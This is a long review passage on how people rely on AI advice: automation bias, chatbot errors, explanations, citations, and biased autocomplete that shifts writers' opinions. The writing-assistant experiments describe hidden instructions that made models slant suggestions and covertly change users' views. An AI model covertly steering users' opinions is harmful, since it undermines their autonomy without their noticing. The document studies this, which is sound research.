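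The findings on algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation conflict less than you might expect from those names. People in the aversion experiments had seen the model make mistakes, while people in the appreciation experiments generally knew only that an algorithm had produced the advice and might well have assumed it was good. The decisions also differed. Choosing whose forecast will determine your pay is close to handing over the decision, while someone taking advice can move part of the way towards it and keep control. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, note that reliance also depends on whether the task seems objective or subjective, and on whether people can override the result.

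Anthis and colleagues tested how seeing a generative tool make errors affects people's willingness to use it. They showed 577 American adults an AI system attempting ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong. Each person then bid for the chance to use the system on new diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Errors on simple diagrams put people off no more than errors on complicated ones.

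Errors reduce use, but in this experiment the effect was surprisingly small. If the system kept performing as it had in the demonstration, a turn with it would be worth 45 cents after one error, 35 after three and 25 after five. Bids fell by only six cents while the value fell by 20. People undervalued the best system most, which looks like aversion, but they also reacted weakly to a fivefold rise in errors, which might be how overreliance begins. They had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have expected to do worse than the demonstration. That could explain why the bids were low, but it explains less well why they fell so little. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show whether people judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's.

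Some of what researchers call automation bias may be people's ordinary tendency to follow advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. Their diagnoses worsened to a similar extent whichever source was named.

Deciding to use a machine is also different from deciding to check it. The flight students underrated the aid but followed it anyway, because it was there and they were busy. At the benefits office, a manager has already decided that caseworkers will use AI drafts, so a caseworker who dislikes the system can't avoid it. Her dislike protects claimants only if it makes her look up the deadline.

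### Chatbots that are sometimes wrong

Experiments with language models come closer to drafting, because the machine writes its answer in sentences and gives reasons. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three of them with 1,372 people in all. Each person tried to solve seven puzzles like the one about the bat and the ball, in which a tempting answer is wrong. Most had a chatbot, GPT-4o, beside the puzzle and could ask it anything or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, at random, always with a short and confident explanation. (The effect of explanations themselves is a separate question.)

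In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, with or without a chatbot. People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles, while those with the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. Those with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

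These averages cover all the puzzles, but people consulted the chatbot on just over half of them. When they did, they adopted its answer 93 per cent of the time if it was right and 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong. On the other puzzles, the published rates imply that they were right about 45 per cent of the time, the same as people without a chatbot. Almost all of the effect therefore came from the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

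The 80 per cent figure also overstates how many correct answers the chatbot displaced. Its wrong answers were ones that people commonly give by themselves, so some who followed it already agreed with it, as Ruth did. If those who asked would otherwise have been right 46 per cent of the time, like the people working alone, and everyone who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one, wrong advice cut their accuracy from 46 to 20 per cent. On those assumptions, about a third of the wrong answers they adopted (26 of every 80) replaced a right one. The share is smaller if people tended to ask about puzzles they could not solve.

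Shaw and Nave call this behavior cognitive surrender, meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where a person uses a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking. In the pooled data, they count any adoption of a wrong answer as surrender, which happened 73 per cent of the time when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. But some people might have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. The wrong answer to these puzzles can tempt even people who think about it, so the count may include many honest mistakes.

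Participants could choose whether to ask the chatbot, which further complicates the result. The comparison between right and wrong answers is fair, because chance decided which the chatbot gave. But the 80 per cent figure covers only people who chose to ask, and those who trusted AI more asked more often. Shaw regards the choice as a strength of the design. In an interview with Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, he argued that showing people a ready-made AI answer is different from letting them decide whether to consult one. Giving people the choice matches the situation of someone with a chatbot open in another window, but a caseworker who approves drafts gets a ready-made answer whether or not she wants it. Sceptics who would never have asked might reject more of the wrong drafts than Shaw and Nave's volunteers did. But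 people who would have worked out the answer themselves now see the machine's version first.

#### Time pressure

The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. On the one puzzle that each person did without the chatbot, 33 per cent of those under time pressure were right, compared with 47 per cent of the others. Time pressure did not make people ask the chatbot more often, and they followed its wrong answers at about the same rate (72 per cent, compared with 75 per cent of the time without time pressure). But when they rejected a wrong answer, they found the right one less often.

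Rosbach and colleagues also had their pathologists make half of their estimates under time pressure, with a similar result. The pathologists abandoned correct judgements for wrong advice no more often than in the untimed estimates, but their final estimates were further from the truth, and they relied more on the AI overall. Goddard and colleagues list time pressure among the conditions that affect automation bias. In these two newer experiments, time pressure seems to have done harm mainly by making people less able to recover from bad advice. If an office gave its caseworkers more time per letter, their corrections might get better but not much more frequent.

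#### Incentives and feedback

If checking is a choice, people should check more when they are rewarded for accuracy. The third experiment tested this with 450 people recruited online. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. The other group got neither the money nor the feedback. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

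| | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4 | 64.2 |
| Chatbot set to be right | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| Chatbot set to be wrong | 30.7 | 45.5 |

People in the rewarded group rejected 42 per cent of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20 per cent in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of the right answers, so they were not just more suspicious of everything. These results support the view that deference is partly a decision about effort. They also fit the suggestion that laboratory studies exaggerate deference when nothing depends on the answer.

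The improvement is less impressive next to the top row, because incentives and feedback made people much better at the puzzles even without a chatbot. A chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered their performance by 19 points from that higher baseline, compared with 12 points for the other group. They made fewer mistakes than the other group, but they still followed more than half of the wrong answers they asked for.

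Shaw and Nave always combined payment for accuracy with feedback, so their separate effects are unknown. The distinction matters for an office, which could reward accuracy but would find it much harder to supply instant feedback. A caseworker who approves a letter with the wrong deadline may never learn of the mistake, whereas people who are told after every puzzle whether their answer was right soon discover that the chatbot is often wrong.

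#### Who follows

In the pooled data, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, while those who enjoyed thinking hard or scored better on a short reasoning test were less likely to. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that wrong advice also impaired the reasoning of physicians trained in AI. The 44 physicians in its trial had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from a language model. One group reasoned less accurately after the researchers planted serious errors in its suggestions for three of the cases. Since every physician had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the course helped.

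### When correcting an error takes work

People who find a mistake in a draft usually have to fix it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomized experiment on whether this extra work makes people less willing to find mistakes. Its 2,784 participants reviewed labels that an AI had suggested for a set of items. The researchers varied how good the AI's first three suggestions were, whether participants earned money for accuracy, and whether they had to correct the errors they flagged.

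When people had to correct suggestions, they engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong ones. Having to supply the right answer seems to have made accepting more attractive instead of making reviewers think harder.

This adds the time it takes to fix errors to the theory of checking as a choice, which included only the time it takes to look for them. Only a person who finds an error has to spend that extra time. For the office, a few minutes of rewriting is worthwhile if it avoids a £50 mistake. But a caseworker with 40 letters left to approve will never hear about the mistake, and those minutes may be all she notices. She can let errors through without deciding to, because a vague doubt about a date no longer seems worth following up.

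A long draft probably makes this worse than a label does. Changing "14" to "28" in a draft is quick, but a caseworker who doubts the reasons given for a refusal has to reread the file and write new ones. If the annotation result carries over, people will correct small slips in drafts but leave weak arguments alone, even when they privately doubt them.

Participants who were sceptical of AI also caught errors more reliably and were more accurate, while those who favoured automation relied on it too much. This agrees with Shaw and Nave's finding about trust and with the study of flight students, in which those who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions made fewer errors. The participants were not assigned their attitudes, so sceptics may differ in other ways, such as how much they like detailed work.

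### Do people and machines do better together?

An office could let the machine send its own letters or not use one at all, so having a person approve machine drafts makes sense for accuracy only if the person and machine together do better than either would alone. Anthis and colleagues call this "strong synergy" and write that human–AI teams have failed to achieve it, partly because people respond badly to errors.

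Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the experimental evidence in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Measured against the better of the two, combinations did better at creating content than at making decisions. They also tended to come out ahead when the person alone outperformed the AI, and behind when the AI alone outperformed the person.

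Several of the experiments above allow a rough version of the same comparison. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except in the last row, which gives median scores for diagnostic reasoning.

| Experiment | People alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, flight task | 84 | 88 | 89 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, least experienced | Not measured | 70 | 62 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, most experienced | Not measured | 70 | 71 |
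| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 46 | 50 | 51 |
| Shaw and Nave, incentives and feedback | 64 | 50 | 63 |
| *Augmentation or erosion?*, trial of GPT-4 | 74 | 92 | 76 |

The mammogram rows combine the published rates for the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. The least experienced radiologists followed most of the wrong suggestions, yet they would have scored higher still by accepting every suggestion without looking. They threw away enough good advice to outweigh the errors they caught. The most experienced did barely better than a rubber stamp. (Accuracy isn't everything here, since missing a cancer is far worse than calling a healthy woman back.)

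In the puzzle experiments, people who weren't very good at the puzzles did slightly better with a chatbot that was right half the time than they did alone. Once incentives and feedback had improved people's own performance, the chatbot no longer helped. These results include puzzles on which people did not consult the chatbot, which brings the score of people with the chatbot closer to that of people alone.

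The last row shows that deferring too little can also do harm. In this trial, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual resources. Access to the model raised the median score by an amount that could easily be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92. Deferring more would have helped these physicians, because wrongly overruling a model that strong does more harm than missing its errors. The researchers suggest that the physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial tested neither explanation.

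*Augmentation or erosion?* reports on a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 105,000 women. Radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 for radiologists working in the usual way. The AI also cut the work of reading the images by 44 per cent. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it cannot show strong synergy, but it does show that the combination can improve on existing practice with real patients.

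The review offers a possible reason why the combination worked in screening and not in the written cases. When an AI marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can look at it in seconds. When an AI proposes a diagnosis in fluent prose, checking it takes the physician nearly as much reasoning as working it out from scratch. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, it would also apply to a caseworker's letter, which contains both kinds of statement. She can quickly compare the appeal deadline with the rule book, but to know whether the draft refuses the claim for good reasons, she has to decide the case herself.

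## Experiments on explanations and citations

A system can give reasons for what its draft says, or link to sources. The letter with the wrong deadline might include an explanation that the claimant has 14 days to appeal because this is an ordinary refusal, or a link to the rule on appeals. Either could help Dana catch the mistake, or reassure her so that she signs sooner. Experimenters have found both results. Which one occurs depends largely on how the explanation for a wrong answer looks to the reader.

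### Reasons that persuade either way

Explanations seemed to help people make better decisions in many early studies, but the AI was usually much more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made them agree with it more often would have raised their scores. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed this advantage by choosing questions that people and the AI answered about equally well. Online workers judged whether 50 reviews, of either beers or books, were mostly positive or negative. The AI judged 84 per cent of them correctly. Other workers answered 20 logic questions from a guide to the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and the AI answered 65 per cent of these correctly.

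Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported the AI's answer. For the LSAT questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences. One of the researchers wrote the arguments for wrong answers to match the tone and length of those for right ones.

On beer reviews, people averaged 82 per cent accuracy alone and 89 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. When they also saw an explanation, they averaged 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. But on beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation accepted the AI's answer more often whether it was right or wrong, which raised their accuracy when it was right and lowered it when it was wrong.

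Book reviews were an exception, since explanations improved people's accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes about books for themselves. Everyone learned after each question whether they had got it right, so they could discover that the AI's advice added little. In a sample of comments, 30 per cent of people judging book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11 per cent of those answering LSAT questions.

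The comments also suggest why highlighting seldom exposed errors. Twenty-nine people said they used the explanations to read faster, and only 17 to check the AI's reasoning. Someone who reads only the highlighted praise at the start of a review can easily miss the complaint at the end.

### Making the check cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations had failed to reduce overreliance in such experiments because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, an explanation should help only when it makes checking much easier.

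They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits, and people had to say which was the real one. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. People could easily solve the smallest without help, so the route saved them little work. In the largest, checking whether the highlighted route crossed a wall was far easier than finding the way out.

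Among 340 people, those who saw only the suggestion followed wrong suggestions more often in medium mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the route made no clear difference in either size, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium mazes. In the largest mazes, highlighting reduced overreliance, and people chose the right exit more often.

The researchers then used the same mazes but made the explanation harder to use by writing out the route as directions ("left, up, right" and so on). People given these directions followed wrong suggestions more often than people who saw the route highlighted, and about as often as people given no explanation. The directions described the same route, so the difference must come from the effort of tracing it.

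In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody followed a wrong suggestion. Fifteen people saw this version, with three wrong suggestions each, so this result is based on only 45 decisions. The color change also marked the software's error, which a real system can do only if it has already detected the error.

In a further experiment with 114 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues found less overreliance when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Shaw and Nave had tested payment only together with feedback, but Vasconcelos and colleagues gave feedback only during practice. Their result suggests that rewards can reduce deference even without feedback during the task, which is mildly encouraging for an office that can't tell its caseworkers which letters were wrong.

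Mazes are an unusually favourable case for explanations because a wrong answer in these experiments always came with a broken route, which anyone could recognise without special knowledge. With the LSAT questions, an argument for a wrong answer could read as smoothly as one for the right answer, and readers had to work through the question to find the flaw.

### A visible flaw that few people used

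Clinicians may not benefit from an explanation even when it shows that a model is using the wrong evidence. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge why patients were in respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0 per cent. Each clinician also read three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps marking the areas of the chest X-rays that the model had relied on.

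The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. Heatmaps may therefore have reduced the harm by about two points, but the result is compatible with anything from a 2.7-point worsening to a 7.2-point improvement.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. The flaw should have been noticeable, because the model's heatmap highlighted bones outside the lungs, where bone density is a clue to age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, possibly because they did not know how to read a heatmap. Even a clinician who saw the problem would have had to make the diagnosis herself, since the heatmap showed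 only that the model had used bad evidence and an 80-year-old can have pneumonia.

Image explanations may add little even when the model is sound. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw an AI's prediction. It rose to 88.5 per cent when they also saw an explanation, but this further gain could easily be due to chance.

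### Longer answers and listed sources

A language model's explanation is itself prose, so its length may sway people. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. The participants saw each question and the model's explanation, and most lacked the expertise to answer the harder questions themselves.

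The researchers scored each person on how often they had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59 or 60 per cent. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers, which readers never saw, scored between 75 and 78 per cent. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

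In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54 per cent with the long explanations and 57 per cent with none. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are now old, but there is no obvious reason readers would respond differently to length in newer ones.

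People responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". The researchers simulated a model whose wording reflects its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match. Readers were then better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers did not improve. Most had no better answer to replace one they doubted, unlike a caseworker who can consult a rule book.

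Sources are supposed to give ordinary readers something similar. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional model called Theta, half of which were wrong. Each answer appeared by itself, with an explanation of about a paragraph, with three links to sources, or with both the explanation and the links. The table shows the percentage of people's final answers that agreed with Theta's.

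| Theta's answer | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2 | 78.2 | 73.4 | 79.9 |
| Wrong | 78.2 | 82.8 | 68.2 | 76.9 |

People agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones when they saw no explanation or sources, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both kinds of answer, much as they did in Bansal and colleagues' study. Sources without an explanation increased agreement with right answers by about six points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by ten.

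Sources alone were the best defence against errors, but adding explanations could still raise overall accuracy if the model's errors were rare enough. If people agreed at the rates seen in the experiment with a model that was right nine times in ten, they would score 74 per cent with both sources and explanations, and 69 per cent with sources alone. They would score 90 per cent by accepting every answer.

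Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people found the right answer 37 per cent of the time if they had clicked and 24 per cent if they had not. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. They still got nearly two thirds of these answers wrong, although the sources were real, relevant and usually accurate. People could do considerably worse with systems that cite irrelevant or invented sources.

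Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with Theta's wrong answer 70 per cent of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 per cent when it did not. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so people may have found those three questions easier for other reasons. Even 70 per cent is high, since readers could have caught the Brazil error, for example, with simple arithmetic and without opening a link.

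### Citations that seem to support the answer

Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a study in which a language model's explanations made physicians agree more with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. A larger question is whether physicians do better when they are given the evidence and have to read it.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians working in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA, along with passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. The physician marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed the original answer.

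The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent to 82.6 per cent. Thirty-seven improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. CORA itself did better, as the published figures imply that it was right on about 87 per cent of the 192 questions that three physicians each rated.

On those 192 questions, CORA was right 92.9 per cent of the time when most of the physicians rating its citations found at least one supporting passage, and 65.8 per cent when they did not. But the same judgements also accompanied serious mistakes. The table covers decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

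| | Physician saw support in a citation | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians thought a citation supported CORA, they were more than twice as likely to adopt its correct advice. But they also gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage on the right disease or drug can appear to prove an answer when it does not.

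The researchers did not assign citation support at random, so the study can't show that adding a supportive-looking citation cuts resistance to wrong advice from 92 per cent to 35. Every physician saw citations and decided after reading them whether they supported the answer. A physician who was already unsure of her own answer might have been more willing both to see support and to switch, while someone confident that CORA was wrong might have judged the same passage more strictly. The researchers told physicians to rate the support separately from whether they believed the answer, but that is hard to do. The questions may also have differed, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others and easier to find support for.

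The estimates of resistance to wrong advice are also based on only 48 decisions, and their uncertainty ranges are wide, at roughly 17 to 53 per cent with perceived support and 79 to 100 per cent without. These ranges don't overlap, so the association between perceived support and resistance is unlikely to be pure chance, but its size is very uncertain.

The study also cannot show that citations caused the overall improvement, because no group saw CORA's answers without citations or reconsidered its own answers without help. The physicians had to rate every passage before they could continue, with relevant sentences already highlighted. Physicians in ordinary work might check much less, since Kim's participants mostly left their sources unopened.

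Despite the 15 harmful switches, the physicians did not defer too much on average. In the 144 decisions in the table's first column, they ended with the right answer 101 times, but they would have been right 121 times if they had always switched to CORA's answer. Even when they saw no support, always switching would have given 50 right answers out of 75, compared with the 40 they achieved. They could not have known this in advance, but it means that a general warning to distrust cited answers could have made their results worse. They needed a better way to tell which citations proved the answer.

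An experiment could settle the causal question by giving physicians right and wrong answers, either without citations or with citations that support the answer, contradict it, or only match its topic. Chanda and colleagues propose a similar experiment. They also cite one in which citations raised people's stated trust in a model's answers even when the citations were picked at random. That is better evidence that the presence of citations can persuade people, but the participants were not experts, and they reported their trust rather than making decisions.

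### When an explanation helps

Together, the experiments suggest that an explanation helps people catch errors if it looks different when the answer is wrong and if people can recognise the difference with much less work than it would take to find the answer themselves. Otherwise, it mostly persuades them that the answer is right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarises a similar argument by Fok and Weld, that explanations rarely help people and AI together outperform either alone because the explanations do not let people verify the answer.

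Recent experiments with language models fit this account. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who could not check a model's solutions accepted more of them, right or wrong, when they saw either the model's step-by-step reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. By contrast, explanations did not increase overreliance in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), where the fact-checking task included links to evidence. Participants' comments suggest that they often used this evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

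The form of the evidence matters too, as it did in the mazes. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made claims about data, and citations opened a window showing the steps and results behind each claim. People tended to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect ones as less accurate with these citations than with no explanation. They also rated incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with the program code for the analysis, presumably because the code was harder to read. The experiments did not test whether people would act on their doubts.

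If the draft gets the appeal deadline wrong, a link that opens at the words "within 28 days" would let Dana see the mistake in seconds. A link to the front page of a long rule book would save her much less work, and an assurance that the deadline follows the usual rules would give her nothing to compare the draft with. When a draft refuses a claim, quotations from the file would let her confirm that the claimant wrote what the draft reports. But if the draft ignores a doctor's letter that favours the claimant, she will find the letter only by reading the file.

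## Experiments on writing with an opinionated assistant

In most of the experiments so far, the machine finished its answer before anyone judged it, but many writing tools suggest text while a person is still writing. Suppose Dana is writing the reasons for a decision herself, and grey text appears whenever she pauses. She types "The claimant reports severe back pain", and the software suggests "but a scan in March was normal". It could have suggested "and her doctor has doubled her painkillers". Both facts are in the file, so she would find nothing to correct, but the first favours refusing the claim and the second favours granting it. An assistant can therefore slant her reasons without suggesting anything false, and checking the rule book won't protect her from that.

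### Restaurant reviews

In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018) tested whether slanted suggestions slant what people write. They had 38 people each write four restaurant reviews on their phones, using a keyboard that suggested words and phrases. The suggestions were skewed toward phrases typical of five-star reviews for two of the reviews and one-star reviews for the other two.

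Raters then scored each sentence from 0 to 2 for positive content. Reviews averaged 1.22 with the positive keyboard and 0.98 with the negative one, a gap about three quarters as large as the effect of rating the restaurant one star higher. The amount of negative content did not clearly change, possibly because even the "negative" keyboard suggested more praise than complaint on average.

The slant did not need a designer. When Arnold and colleagues trained a keyboard on equal numbers of reviews with each star rating, the phrases it offered at the start of sentences still tended to be more positive than what reviewers had really written. (Current models can also distort how their users' opinions come across without being told to take a side, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026).)

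Participants also rated each restaurant before and after writing. Their ratings rose by 0.27 stars with the positive keyboard and by 0.10 with the negative one, but chance could easily produce that difference. With only 38 people, the experiment was probably too small to detect a modest change of opinion. Participants might also have taken the suggestions as a hint about what the researchers wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. Arnold and colleagues called the suggestions "shortcuts" to reduce this risk, though at least one participant guessed that positive and negative wording mattered.

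### Arguing about social media

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans, recruited online, to write at least five sentences in reply to a discussion post about whether social media is good for society. The sample was large enough to detect a modest change of opinion. The researchers randomly assigned 507 people to write alone, 508 to write with an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 to write with one that criticised it.

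Both assistants used GPT-3, an early large language model. When a writer paused for three quarters of a second, the software sent the model the text so far, preceded by a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. In trials with only this instruction, GPT-3 had tended to go along with writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers had the software insert another hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. The suggestion appeared letter by letter, and the writer could accept it a word at a time with the tab key. The assistants took the intended side in 86 per cent of the full sentences they suggested.

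#### What people wrote

The researchers recruited another 500 people to judge which side each sentence took. People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28 per cent of their sentences and that it is bad in 38 per cent. People were 2.04 times more likely to argue that it is good with the favourable assistant, and 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad with the critical one.

These figures come from a logistic regression, which normally compares odds, so they probably mean that the odds of such sentences doubled, not their share. Doubling the odds would raise favourable sentences from 28 per cent to about 44, and critical ones from 38 per cent to about 55. That is still a large change in what people said, or thought they were saying, in public.

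Most participants did not leave the writing to the assistant, though they may have wanted to finish quickly. They earned $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, and accepting suggestions saves typing. They still wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, wrote about 25 per cent jointly with the assistant, and accepted 11.5 per cent whole. About one in four participants accepted nothing, and one in ten let the assistant write more than three quarters of the post.

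Jakesch and colleagues also compared fast and slow writers. They scored each post from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good). On average, an assistant moved posts by 0.29 towards the view it favoured. The shift was 0.38 among people who took less than 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes, so haste seems to explain only part of the effect.

People chose their own pace, which weakens this comparison. Accepting suggestions makes writing quicker, so the fast group would contain more people who accepted them even if everyone had read them with equal care. Slow writers may also have spent the extra time on something other than weighing the suggestions.

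#### What people thought afterwards

The assistants also shifted people's answers in the survey that followed, which convenience cannot explain because the survey offered no suggestions to accept. Among people who had written alone, 35 per cent said that social media is good for society, compared with 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant. Across all the answers, the favourable assistant shifted attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction. Merely having an assistant can't have caused both shifts, because they went in opposite directions.

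The assistants shifted the views expressed in the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations, more than twice as much as they shifted the writers' attitudes. Anyone who judged the writers' beliefs by their posts would have overestimated how many had changed their minds.

Few people noticed the assistant's slant. When it supported the writer's view, 10 per cent said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. When it opposed the writer's view, 30 per cent said so, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced. Only about 20 per cent of the people whose view it opposed thought it had influenced their argument.

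The researchers waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before taking part, because stating an opinion beforehand might have made people stick to it. Participants were randomly assigned to groups, so their true earlier opinions should have been about the same in each, but the opinions they remembered differed by 0.14 standard deviations depending on the treatment. People seem to have revised their memory of their old opinion as their opinion changed, which would help explain why they did not notice the change. It would also mean that some people whom the assistant persuaded may appear in the results as having agreed with it all along.

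Only about 14 per cent of participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions, and the question about social media did not come straight after the writing. Both facts make it less likely that participants were trying to please the researchers, though people can pick up on what an experimenter wants without being able to say so.

### Opinions measured weeks earlier

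Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues made two obvious improvements by measuring opinions before the experiment and testing more than one topic. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports their two experiments with 2,582 people. Both were preregistered, meaning that the researchers stated their plans publicly before collecting the data.

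*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the two experiments in more detail. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardised tests. One group wrote alone. A second group had a GPT-3.5 assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments for testing, then wrote without an assistant. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about testing, mixed with questions on unrelated subjects to hide the purpose.

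On a scale from 1 to 5, people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. That is equivalent to almost half of them moving one step, such as from 3 ("not sure") to 4. The assistant also moved people further than the fixed list did.

The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 per cent of people who accepted none of the suggested words, so reading suggestions and ignoring them may not prevent influence. But people were not randomly assigned to accept nothing, so comparing this group with everyone who wrote alone is not a fair experiment. In the social media study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing probably began less keen on testing than average, and the comparison understates how far they moved. They may also have differed in ways that make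 the comparison overstate the shift.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each of them wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the subject. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

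People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards the view it promoted, while people who wrote alone did not, so writing about the subject does not by itself explain the shift.

#### Warnings that did not help

Few people in the first experiment had noticed the assistant's bias, so Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected that pointing it out would protect people. In the second experiment, they warned some participants about the bias before writing and told others right afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

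With 1,097 people divided among several groups, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, so it does not show that such warnings are useless. It does make a large benefit unlikely. (Other experiments have tested warnings on other tasks.)

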